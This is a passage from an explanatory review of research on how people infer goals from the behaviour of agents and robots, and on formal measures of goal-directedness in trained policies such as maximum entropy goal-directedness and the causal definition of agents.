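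The standard model still does well when the mistakes are small. It matched people slightly better than the new model did on puzzle films with only a few false steps. It also handled poor planning in the block task, probably because the agent needed to undo only one or two moves. When Alanqary and colleagues asked viewers afterwards, 81% said they had noticed a mistake in the puzzle films that contained one, and 70% did for the block films. Viewers correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. People can therefore infer a goal even when they can't say what mistake the agent made.

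When the agent really does have a goal, this tolerance of mistakes helps a teacher or helper recognise what it is attempting. But it also makes a goal explanation harder to refute. A policy that opened the nearest door whenever it held a key would make the same moves as the agent trying for the red gem. An observer willing to assume poor planning can still explain those moves by the goal of reaching the red gem, even though the agent never gets there.

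### Plans that are easy to predict

Inverse planning is also demanding, because the observer has to compare every reasonable way of reaching every goal. This is manageable for a dot in a small maze, but when there are many ways to reach each goal, people seem to use a simpler method.

In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) asked 47 adults in Japan to watch an agent collect coloured parts to build an item. There were several copies of each part, so the agent could build the same item by many routes. After seeing part of the agent's path, participants rated four candidate items. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.765 with full inverse planning and 0.916 with a model that favours plans that are easy to predict from the agent's current position.

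Full inverse planning uses the probability of the agent's actions under each plan, P(actions | plan). The new model differs only in replacing this term with the probability that the agent is following the plan given its actions, P(plan | actions), which it calculates from the effort needed to finish the plan. An observer who reasons this way gives too little weight to whether the agent's earlier moves were a sensible start on the plan. For example, if the agent walked past a closer copy of a part the plan requires, that is evidence against the plan, but the observer overlooks it because the remaining steps look so straightforward.

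The gap between the models is probably larger here than in everyday life, since Nakahashi and Yamada designed the nine displays so that the two models would favour different items. The effect of difficulty is more informative. Full inverse planning matched people less well the more kinds of part the agent still had to collect (a correlation of −0.71), while the other model showed no such decline. A few participants fitted full inverse planning better, so the bias is common but not universal. An operator watching a robot with many possible routes may therefore think first of the goal that is easiest to picture the robot completing.

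### Models of the agent and models of the viewer

Matching human judgments shows that inverse planning describes observers, and researchers need other tests to find out whether it also describes agents.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a model observer that learns how efficient each agent is. Instead of using one fixed β, the observer estimates a separate β for each agent, along with the agent's preferences, from eight introductory films. An agent that wanders repeatedly gets a low β, so the observer no longer treats its wandering as unlikely. The benchmark asks which of two endings is less plausible. When an agent had repeatedly gone to one object and then went to another, the model picked out the implausible ending 99.7% of the time. Two neural networks trained to imitate agents' behaviour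 scored 26% and 48%, where chance is 50%. The benchmark takes its correct answers from findings about infants' expectations, so the result adds no new human judgments, but it does show that assuming stable preferences can make a large difference when an observer has seen only a few examples.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated walkers who chose among 24 destinations according to preferences and beliefs that the researchers had set. The researchers trained a neural network to recover those preferences and beliefs, and checked its answers against the ones they had set, not against people's judgments. They used inverse planning as an approximate upper limit on how well any method could do, because the simulated walkers took nearly shortest paths to their destinations. In other settings, they point out, someone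 has to specify by hand how the agent moves and what it values, and accuracy can fall when real behaviour breaks those assumptions.

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, show that viewers can infer a goal from movements the agent didn't plan. They wanted to make animated films in which, for instance, a robot appears to help a cheese cube reach a coloured tile. They first gave the robot the goal of helping and let it plan its own moves. In one of these films the cheese didn't need help, so the robot went to its own tile, and a viewer couldn't tell that it was helpful. They then had a program search for the sequence of moves that would make an inverse planner most confident that the robot was helping. In the resulting film the robot pushes the cheese to its tile and steps back.

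In one study, human viewers were nine times as likely to recognise the intended relationship between two characters in films made by this method as in films made by ordinary planning. In the optimised films, the program chose the characters' moves, and even whether the cheese's unreliable steps succeeded, solely for their effect on the audience. Viewers can therefore recognise a goal more easily in a character that isn't pursuing one than in a character whose moves a planner chose to reach that goal.

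## How far people explain robots and trained agents by goals

In the inverse-planning experiments, the experimenters told people that the moving dots were intelligent aliens trying to reach particular places. Someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor isn't told whether it has a goal, and has to decide whether to explain its behavior by one. Researchers have studied that decision mostly by showing people pictures, videos or records of what a machine did and collecting their explanations.

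The results look contradictory. Students judged a humanoid robot in a kitchen much as they judged a woman in the same kitchen. Most people who read picture stories about another humanoid robot leaned towards explaining its behaviour mechanically. Of 72 people asked to predict what a medical program would do, one mentioned its goal. Part of the disagreement goes away once we separate three meanings of "default" that the studies address: people may bring up goals unprompted, choose them more often than other explanations, or keep using them after being corrected.

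### A cook called Ellis

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 university students pictures of a cook called Ellis, who was a woman for 47 of them and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Each student saw eight scenes, each with a one-line description such as "Ellis mops the floor", "Ellis burns the cake" or "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner". The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was on a seven-point scale. They then rated how plausible seven possible causes were, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event, a passing state and a disposition.

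On average, students rated intentionality at 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. They rated the robot slightly lower for control over what it did (4.08 against 4.61 for the woman). Across eight scenes and seven causes, the groups differed reliably in twelve of 56 comparisons, and nine of those twelve concerned goals or dispositions.

Students found a goal less plausible as the cause of the robot's fantastic cake than of the woman's (5.8 against 6.4), but more plausible as the cause of the robot's burnt cake (2.3 against 1.4), broken glass (2.5 against 1.6) and frustration (3.8 against 2.2). Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more inclined to do undesirable things on purpose. But all four of the robot's ratings are closer than the woman's to the middle of the scale, where people put answers they are unsure of, and the students agreed with one another slightly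 less about the robot. Uncertainty would therefore explain the ratings equally well. The difference over dispositions may come from the wording, since the Swedish term can also mean a personality trait, and some students may not have wanted to attribute a personality to a robot.

The groups were too small for the comparisons to detect small differences, so the judgments were similar but not necessarily the same. A more serious limitation is that the students never had to come up with a goal themselves. Every page listed a conscious goal among the causes, and much of the interpretation was already in the descriptions, since a photograph of a robot in a kitchen can't show that it is lying. The study is good evidence that people who are offered a goal explanation find it about as plausible for a humanoid robot as for a person, but not of how many would have thought of one.

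In their review *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, Schellen and Wykowska (2019) report that de Graaf and Malle found a similar match in 2018, when participants rated how intentional human and robot behaviours were. Schellen and Wykowska caution that people who rate a picture or a written scenario, as in both studies, are thinking about the behaviour in the abstract and may react differently to a robot in the same room.

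### Choosing between machinery and mind

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, wrote 34 short stories about the humanoid robot iCub, each told in three photographs. Below each story were two explanations, one citing a mechanical cause, such as calibration, and the other citing a mental state, such as curiosity. The 106 Italian participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (fully mechanistic) to 100 (fully mentalistic).

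The average score was 40.73. Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards the mechanistic explanations overall and 27 towards the mentalistic ones. If "default" means the explanation people choose most often, this result is evidence against a mentalistic default, at least for this robot.

Scores for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Nine of the 34 stories scored above the midpoint, and eight of those nine showed a person with the robot. The published scores average about 50 for the 13 stories with a person and about 35 for the other 21. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between the social and solitary stories, but they tested whether participants who gave high scores to one social story also gave high scores to the others, not whether social stories scored higher on average. Their scores suggest that people more readily see a mind in iCub when it is dealing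 with someone.

Participants could also choose the mechanistic explanation and still think iCub had a goal. In one of the stories, reproduced by Schellen and Wykowska, iCub receives three coins and looks at them. The mentalistic explanation is that iCub thinks it deserves more, and the mechanistic one is that iCub is counting. But people count to find out how many there are, so a participant who chose "counting" rejected the idea that iCub felt cheated, not the idea that it had a goal. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences without the pictures, from 0 for totally mechanistic to 10 for totally mentalistic. The mechanistic sentences averaged 4.3, and Marchesi and colleagues rewrote 15 of their 35 pairs as a result. The score of 40.73 therefore measures how willing people were to attribute mental states, and it probably understates how often they thought iCub had a goal.

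*The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) describes an experiment by Fiala and colleagues that has the same problem. When people could say either that a robot "identified" the location of a box or that it "knew" the location, they preferred "identified", which doesn't attribute a mental state. But a robot may identify where a box is in order to fetch it. People can avoid mental-state words and still base their predictions on a goal, as Csibra and Gergely think infants do.

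Thellman and Ziemke also point out a difficulty with asking people directly whether a robot has a mind. The question sounds like one about what robots really are, so people may answer no even after describing the robot's behaviour in mental terms. Like Datteri, they note that very few studies measure prediction.

### The same journey in three vocabularies

Because each iCub story shows a different action, an experimenter can't easily tell whether people respond to what the robot did or to how the sentences describe it. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform meant to separate the two. A simulated wheeled robot drives around a bookshop or a small flat on a user's instructions, and a language model then describes the journey in one of three vocabularies. In the mentalistic version,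 the robot believes it knows the way and intends to reach the shelf. In the teleological version, the purpose of the movement is to reach the location the user asked for. The mechanistic version lists coordinates and motor commands. An experimenter can show the same journey with any of these descriptions or with none, and compare what people say about the robot.

Pisaneschi and colleagues have reported example conversations but no data from participants, so we don't yet know how people respond to the platform. The examples show how hard it is to build the comparison. When the user sends the robot to the shelf of wellness books, at coordinates −1.56 and −1.59, the mechanistic version reports a command with a forward speed of −1.56 and a sideways speed of −1.59. The language model has given the destination's coordinates as speeds, so the sentence sounds like a description of the machinery but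 isn't one. In another exchange, the user asks the mechanistic version for its goal, and it replies that its goal is to arrive at the target location.

The choice of vocabulary could in principle also change the robot's route, because the language model that selects the robot's actions receives that vocabulary as an input. An experimenter could keep the behaviour constant by recording one journey and attaching all three accounts to it.

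### Watching an agent learn

iCub and Ellis appeared in scenes that researchers had staged. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, used agents that really were learning by reinforcement. In their first study, nine people watched videos of a small figure learning to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid, without falling into a hole. They thought aloud while they watched, and Hilpert and colleagues split what they said into 264 statements.

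Only 23 of the statements were about the agent's goals, while 50 were about how it made decisions, 36 about what it knew and 18 about how it learned. Participants readily talked about the agent as if it had a mind. A typical remark was that it remembered which square had led to a hole. The setting encouraged such remarks, because the figure on the ice looked human and one of the two questions was "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?" People who saw the training in short clips made about three times as many statements as people who saw it in full-length videos.

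One participant inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". Hilpert and colleagues give this as an example of people projecting their own idea of a task onto an agent, since the reward didn't include safety. But "safely" may still be a fair description of the trained behaviour. Falling into a hole ends the attempt in this game, so a policy rewarded only for reaching the exit will still learn to avoid holes. The description misleads an observer who then expects the agent to avoid hazards that never stopped it from reaching the exit.

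The second study had 34 participants, recruited online, and two tasks. In one, a cleaning robot crossed a room, picking up dirt and avoiding vases on its way to an exit. In the other, a robot arm pushed a box of medication across a table to a patient. Hilpert and colleagues replaced the human-like figure with a plain robot icon and showed three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. After each clip, participants answered an open question on each of the four themes from the first study, which gave 816 responses.

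The researchers told participants each robot's objectives and rewards and then asked what goals it had, so this study can't show how often people think of goals. It is more informative about the kinds of goal they supply. Besides the goal of finishing the task, participants gave the robots goals of working quickly, accurately or gently. For the early clips, they often said that the robot was trying to learn about its surroundings, for example to "map the area out in more detail". The cleaning robot was rewarded for cleaning up dirt and reaching the exit, not for making maps, and it wandered early in training because it had learned very little. Some participants attributed the wandering to curiosity instead. Such answers had almost disappeared by the last clips, when the robots were doing their tasks well.

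A few participants, however, said they doubted the robot had any goal in mind, even though a researcher had described its objective and asked what its goals were.

### What people say about a game-playing agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether people pick up an agent's goal from its play or from what researchers show them about it. They trained an agent on a simple strategy game of tanks, forts and towns. Each turn, the agent had to attack one of four targets. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. The 124 participants had never studied AI, though most had played similar games. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted what the agent would attack, explained why, and then saw what it did.

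A control group saw only the game. A second group also saw maps of the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's calculations. A third saw bars showing how many points of each type the agent expected from each option, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, everyone described the agent's method in their own words.

Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars showing its expected points. The final question didn't mention goals, but the researchers had described the bars to participants as the AI's prediction of its future score, and people who have studied such predictions for over an hour will naturally mention the score.

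Participants who hadn't seen the bars still had ideas about the agent's goals. At the fourth decision, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly target, and the agent attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. 77% of all participants predicted wrongly, mostly because they expected it to attack the tank. Some chose the tank because it had the least health left, and others because it was the greatest threat to the agent's allies. Both are reasonable goals for a player, but they led people to do slightly worse than random guessing among the four targets.

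The bars helped some people notice things that the agent's play alone didn't reveal. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, said in effect that the agent was paranoid about hurting its friends. This description fit the agent's predictions. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friends while trying out random actions, and its predictions still included the penalty for such accidents after the random attacks had stopped. So a word from human psychology can accurately summarize a network's outputs when people can see those outputs.

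On other turns, participants could predict the agent's choice from a simple rule, without supposing that the agent wanted anything. At the sixth decision, the control group predicted best, and one of its members chose correctly because the target had the lowest health of all the enemies. People who saw both maps and bars did worst on that turn, and some of them described trying to take every number into account.

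### Predicting without a goal

People can predict an agent without attributing a goal to it, either by using a rule about low health or by relying on remembered cases, as in imitation-style prediction. Psychologists have a related theory of categorisation, in which a person recognises a new bird as a robin by its resemblance to robins they remember, not by applying a definition.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, turned this into a model that can compete with goal inference. The model starts with a set of examples showing what the agent did in various situations, and a measure of how similar any two situations are. For a new situation, the probability of an action a is a weighted average:

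P(a | new situation) = Σ wᵢ P(a | situation i) / Σ wᵢ, summing over the other situations i

Here wᵢ is the similarity between situation i and the new one. Suppose a medical program gave a drug to a patient whose blood tests closely resemble those of a new patient (w = 0.9), and withheld it from a patient whose tests resemble them less (w = 0.3). The predicted probability that the new patient will get the drug is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. In the full model, the other situations include ones the observer hasn't seen, so each prediction also depends on the predictions for similar cases, but still not on what the drug is for.

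The rival model is a version of inverse planning that infers the agent's rewards and then plans with them. The two models often make the same predictions. Both predict that the maze-runner will go north while the exit is in the north wall, but only the imitation model still predicts north after the exit moves. Observers who use different methods can therefore have the same expectations throughout training and opposite ones after a distribution shift.

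Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people online to find out which method people use to predict an agent's actions. About half saw examples from a program that treats a simulated patient. Each example showed a bar chart of six test results and the treatment the program chose, one of four combinations of two drugs. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and tests. The other participants saw an agent moving around a grid of coloured squares, where the colour of a square determined its reward. Everyone predicted the agent's action in nine new situations and then briefly explained how they decided. One researcher classified the explanations and another checked the classifications.

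| | Medical task | Grid of coloured squares |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 75 |
| Described comparing similar cases | 78% | 15% |
| Described the agent's goal | one person | 27% |
| Too vague to classify | about 20% | 58% |
| Average accuracy | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.38 |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the medical task, a typical participant reported looking for patients with similar blood tests. The accuracy scores support these reports. Participants were more accurate when Lage and colleagues chose examples to suit the imitation model (0.45) rather than goal inference (0.33).

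Reasoning from a goal would have worked in the medical task, at least for a computer. When each model was given examples that suited it, the goal-inference model correctly predicted seven of the nine test cases and the imitation model six. People probably struggled because they didn't know what the drugs did. Planning a treatment requires knowing how it will change the next set of results, and a bar chart with invented names doesn't show that. The one person who mentioned a goal had worked out that a certain treatment was meant to lower the middle bars.

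In the grid, the 20 people who described a goal scored 0.66, while the 11 who described comparing similar cases scored 0.27, not much better than guessing. This is the most direct evidence here that thinking about goals helps people predict an artificial agent. But participants chose their own methods, so those who described goals may simply have been more attentive. Both groups were also small, and more than half of the grid's participants were in neither.

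Lage and colleagues computed the grid agent's policy with a planning algorithm that finds the best route for a given set of rewards. Such an agent pursues the rewarded squares by construction, so people who inferred a goal from its efficient behaviour would be right if they identified the right squares. Some instead thought the agent was trying to get to the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour. The score of 0.66 shows how well goal explanations work when the agent really has the goal, which isn't guaranteed for a trained neural policy.

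### Why the studies disagree

Someone who believes people have a strong default of explaining things by goals can argue that most of these studies underestimate it. On this view, people think of goals before they reflect, but a questionnaire gives them time to reflect and reminds them that robots are machines. Heider and Simmel's first group saw living things in the film without prompting, and Hilpert's participants found a purpose even in the wandering of a robot that had barely begun to learn. Over half the explanations in Lage's grid were too vague to classify, and some of the people who gave them may have thought of a goal without saying so.

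The opposing view is that people explain a machine by a goal when the circumstances make a goal easy to see, and explain it in other ways when they don't. A good deal of evidence supports this. Datteri describes an experiment in which Terada and colleagues (2007) showed people a motorised wheelchair and asked which of Dennett's three stances they preferred for explaining it. More people chose the intentional stance when the chair reacted to events than when it moved in a regular cycle. Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch, in *Effects of Robot Body Movements on the Adoption of the Intentional Stance*, found that people sometimes ascribed intentions to an abstract robotic object because of the way it moved, which is less often than one would expect if explaining machines by goals were a strong default.

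People also treat an opponent differently depending on what they believe it is. Schellen and Wykowska cite studies of economic games in which players cooperated less readily with a computer than with a person, and didn't punish the computer for unfair offers. In a brain-imaging study that Datteri describes, people played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a small humanoid robot they believed to be intelligent, and a random number generator. Two brain regions that researchers associate with thinking about other minds responded only to the human opponent. Later studies have partly revised that result, and it concerns minds more than goals, but it suggests that people don't automatically treat every agent alike.

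It can be hard to tell whether people are responding to a robot's goal. Yamaji and colleagues built mobile rubbish bins that moved towards litter and then twisted and bowed, and children often put the litter in. The researchers concluded that the children had understood what the bins intended. But a child who sees litter on the floor beside a bin can put it in without attributing any intentions to the bin. Schellen and Wykowska use the study to show how easily researchers can treat a measure of successful interaction as a measure of goal attribution.

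The evidence favours the second view if "default" means the explanation people choose most often. Among the explanations that could be classified, goals were the most common in the grid task but nowhere near the most common in the medical task. Questionnaires making people cautious can't account for a difference that large, because both groups answered the same question. It isn't clear which difference between the tasks caused it. Lage and colleagues suspect that familiarity matters. The grid was also spatial, so a goal could be a place one could point to, and participants could see the whole grid at once. They could tell what each move would do, whereas the effects of the drugs were unknown. Terada's wheelchair study is better evidence about movement because the object stayed the same, though observers had to pick from a list of stances.

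It is less certain that people explain agents by goals by default if "default" means what they come up with unprompted. Heider and Simmel's film remains the clearest case, but the filmmakers designed its shapes' movements to look like action. Hilpert's first study asked participants about the agent's brain, and Anderson's participants could see the score. The studies of trained agents are therefore good evidence that people readily explain behavior by goals when something invites them to, but weak evidence about whether they do so unprompted.

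How an operator naturally explains a machine may depend on the job. Someone watching a drone sees an object moving towards places, as people did in the grid, and may be more likely to ask where it is trying to go. A clinician supervising a program that adjusts drug doses sees columns of numbers and past decisions, as people did in the medical task, and may be more likely to ask what the program did for the last similar patient. This is an extrapolation, since the participants were students, online workers and other members of the public, none of whom were operating the machine. Pilots and drone operators have hours of practice with one system and reasons to care about being right, either of which could change how they explain it.

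### After someone explains how the robot works

Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues (2023), in *The role of prior exposure*, tested whether learning about robots makes people less likely to see a mind in them. They gave half of the iCub questionnaire to 134 Italian high-school students aged 18 or 19, who then attended a 45-minute lecture on how robots work and what they are for. At the end, the students watched two videos of a person watching films with iCub. The first showed the scene as that person saw it, and the second revealed an experimenter in another room controlling the robot's speech and movements. The students then completed the other half of the questionnaire.

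The scores rose from about 35 to about 42, although Roselli and colleagues had expected them to fall. Among the 37 students from technical courses, scores rose from 40 to 54. The researchers suggest that people may simply come to like things more as they see more of them.

The study's design can't establish that the tendency to see minds in robots survives correction, or even grows stronger after it. Students answered different questions before and after the lecture, and the average scores for individual stories in the original study ranged from 10 to 78, so one half of the test could score several points higher than the other even if no student had changed their mind. No group took both halves without the lecture. The second video may also have given students a good reason to choose mentalistic explanations, because it showed a human controlling iCub, and so there were real intentions behind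 what the robot did, although they were not the robot's.

The students' starting scores are another problem for a study of persistence. At around 35, the scores already leaned towards the mechanistic explanations, so most of the students didn't hold the belief that the lecture was supposed to correct.

Anderson's participants come a little closer to a test, because they saw the agent's actual choice after each prediction. Their accuracy varied widely between decisions and showed no general improvement over the 14 decisions. But the decisions differed in difficulty, and a wrong prediction doesn't show which assumption was at fault. Someone who expected the agent to protect its friends could decide that it had made a mistake, or that it was protecting them in a cleverer way.

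A proper test would start with people who already believe something specific about a machine, such as that a robot is heading for the door. The experimenter would tell some of them that the robot's network responds to bright rectangles, then ask everyone where the robot will go in a room with a closed door and a sunlit window.

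## What it would take for a trained policy to have a goal

The studies of robots and game-playing agents measured how readily people attribute goals to machines. Whether those people are right depends on the machine and on what counts as having a goal. Researchers have proposed three main criteria. On the predictive criterion, a policy has a goal when assuming it has one predicts its behaviour well. On the causal criterion, it has a goal when it would act differently if its actions had different effects. On the internal criterion, it has a goal when its network represents some outcome and that representation drives its behaviour.

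Three simple policies help compare these criteria. Each runs mazes in which a corridor leads to a T-junction, with the exit down one of the two side passages. In the training mazes, the walls were red when the exit was on the right and blue when it was on the left.

- The planner finds the exit in its camera image and takes the shortest path to it.
- The memorized route turns right between red walls and left between blue ones.
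- The always-right rule turns right at every junction.

The planner and the memorized route escape every training maze, and the always-right rule escapes half of them. In a red training maze, all three make the same moves.

### Whether a goal predicts the behaviour

Inverse planning takes it for granted that the thing being watched has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, added the possibility that it is a device following a fixed rule. Their calculation gives both explanations an equal chance at the start and then compares how well they predict what the thing did:

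P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_device is the average probability of the observed actions under a large set of rules. M_agent is the same kind of average over a set of goals, each paired with an agent that usually takes the best step towards its goal but sometimes slips. The observer doesn't know how often the agent slips, so M_agent also averages over every possible rate.

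Orseau and colleagues applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could respond only to what was in the square ahead and to its own last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules.

The same formulas also work for the three maze-runners. Suppose an observer watches a runner in a red maze take ten steps to the right along a straight passage, with the exit ahead of it and three other candidate destinations behind it. An agent heading for the exit would make these moves with probability 1/11, and the exit is one of four candidates, so M_agent is about 1/44, or 0.023. The device average is smaller, 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 0.0035, because an observer who assumes a device has to learn from the moves which of four actions the rule prescribes, whereas an observer who assumes a goal can predict the direction from the start.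 The probability that the runner is an agent is 0.87, and it is the same for all three policies because they made the same moves.

Now suppose the walls are still red, but the exit and the other candidates are all on the left. The planner turns left, and after ten steps its probability of being an agent is 0.96. The memorized route and the always-right rule go right, away from every candidate, and their probability is about 0.0004. This corrects the earlier result, but only after the observer has seen a maze in which the policies behave differently.

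In the grid experiments, the model classified one triangle that ran in circles, and another that turned whenever it met a wall, as almost certainly devices. A triangle that went straight to a balloon counted as an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away also counted as an agent, because the goal predicted its wandering path poorly but the rules predicted it even worse. A triangle that set off towards one balloon and then went to another counted as an agent only when the model allowed goals to change. Researchers have since applied the same comparison to policies that pursue an unintended goal.

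A policy can count as an agent on this criterion even if it only reacts to its inputs. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts many of its moves.

### Measuring goal-directedness without making it trivial

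Any behaviour is optimal for some goal, so a search for the best-fitting goal will always find one. For example, a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) could give a point for each action the policy takes and nothing for any other. The planner, the always-right rule and Dennett's lectern therefore all maximize some utility function.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that avoids this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts with a utility function U. For each average score on U that a policy could achieve, the method finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. These policies form a family that runs from random behaviour to the best possible, so an incompetent agent can still count as having a goal. In a Markov decision problem, they are softmax policies like the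 ones in inverse planning, with one policy for each value of β. MEG takes whichever of them best predicts the real policy's actions, and subtracts how well random guessing would do:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β is the softmax policy, n is the number of available actions, the sum covers all decisions, and E is the average over situations the real policy encounters.

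For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting softmax policy also goes towards it 80% of the time. The average log probability it gives the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

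Calculating MEG for the three maze-runners' turns at the junction gives these results:

| Mazes | Outcome scored | Planner | Memorized route | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red training mazes only | Reaching the exit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All training mazes | Reaching the exit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Exit on either side, whatever the wall colour | Reaching the exit | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| All training mazes | Ending up on the right | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

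In the training mazes, the memorized route is as goal-directed as the planner, but it is not goal-directed at all when wall colour no longer correlates with the exit's position. MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it is measured, so its value can change after a distribution shift, a limitation MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

MEG blocks the trivial result by letting the researcher leave the policy's own actions out of the utility function. If U can depend only on the state of the world, such as which square the runner is in, many policies no longer fit perfectly. For a policy that circles a pillar clockwise forever, a utility function over actions could reward every clockwise step, but one over squares cannot favour clockwise over anticlockwise circling, because both pass through the same squares equally often. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated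 utility functions as another possible remedy.

Leaving out the actions doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, as the last row of the table shows. The always-right rule scores the maximum for ending up on the right, because its action can be inferred from its position. Calling this a goal is consistent with the measure. A policy that has a goal may also score low because the researcher didn't measure the outcome it brings about. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence of a goal that a chosen set of variables provides.

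They tested the measure in a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As they made the agent's actions more random, its MEG for the best-fitting utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.09. They then took the best possible policy and enlarged the goal from one square to four. Its MEG for the reward function fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at the goal when more policies can do well. But its MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy was still heading for the nearest goal squares.

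They also proved that MEG cannot always separate a final goal from a step on the way to it. If the runner's actions can affect its escape only through which door it reaches, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the doors as towards escaping. An observer could reasonably say that it wants to reach a door, and would not find out that it wanted to escape unless the door stopped leading outside.

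Both methods require the researcher to specify candidate goals, or at least a class of them. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask a more general question, which is whether the policy looks like one that optimization for some goal produced. They describe three ways to generate a policy:

- choose it at random from all possible policies;
- choose a reward function at random, then take a policy that is close to optimal for it;
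- do the same with a sparse reward function, which gives reward in only a few places, so that a good policy has to look further ahead.

A policy's goal-directedness is how much more likely a more goal-directed method is to produce it than a less goal-directed one. In practice, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives the reward-based method a 90% probability, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was how often the policy chose to stay where it was. Goal-directed policies did this less often and kept more states within reach.

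This makes it possible to score a policy without guessing its goal, but it doesn't tell an operator where the machine is going. The classifier's labels record how Xu and Rivera made each policy, so its success shows that optimized policies usually look different from random ones. The memorized route would get the same score as the planner in any one training maze, because there they are the same policy.

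### Whether the policy would change if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets this definition because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price and it found out. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to show what is wrong with judging a system only by its behavior, as they say Orseau and colleagues' method does.

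They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two probabilities swap. Once the mouse has learned about the change, it will choose left if its goal is the cheese, because it will probably slip to the right. If it keeps choosing right, it isn't doing so to get the cheese.

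A further experiment can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that identifies a system's decisions and goals, and prove that it is correct under certain assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which is too much to expect of a neural network.

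By this definition, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. Training would have produced a different policy if the actions had had different effects, but the policy cannot adapt once training ends. Similarly, a thermostat will keep switching on the heater even after someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat is an agent only if we include its designers, who would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room.

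Suppose somebody reverses the maze-runners' steering, so that the command for left turns them right. The always-right rule and the memorized route keep giving the same commands as before. So does the planner, if its model of how it moves is fixed. It will work out the correct path to the exit and then go the wrong way. To pass the test, it would have to detect the change or receive a corrected model of its steering.

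Moving the exit gives a less clear result, because the planner then goes somewhere else. If the researcher counts the camera image as an input, only that input has changed, and the planner's function from images to commands is the same. If the researcher leaves the image out of the model, the planner seems to adapt its policy to a change in the world. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes. MacDermott and colleagues raise a related objection. A researcher can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for how its environment works, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the description that has them.

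For an operator, testing a policy by intervention matters more than the strict verdict on frozen policies. Moving the exit, blocking a passage or reversing the steering can distinguish a policy that plans from one that memorized a route, but running more red training mazes with exits on the right cannot. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only in situations where they coincide with the true ones.

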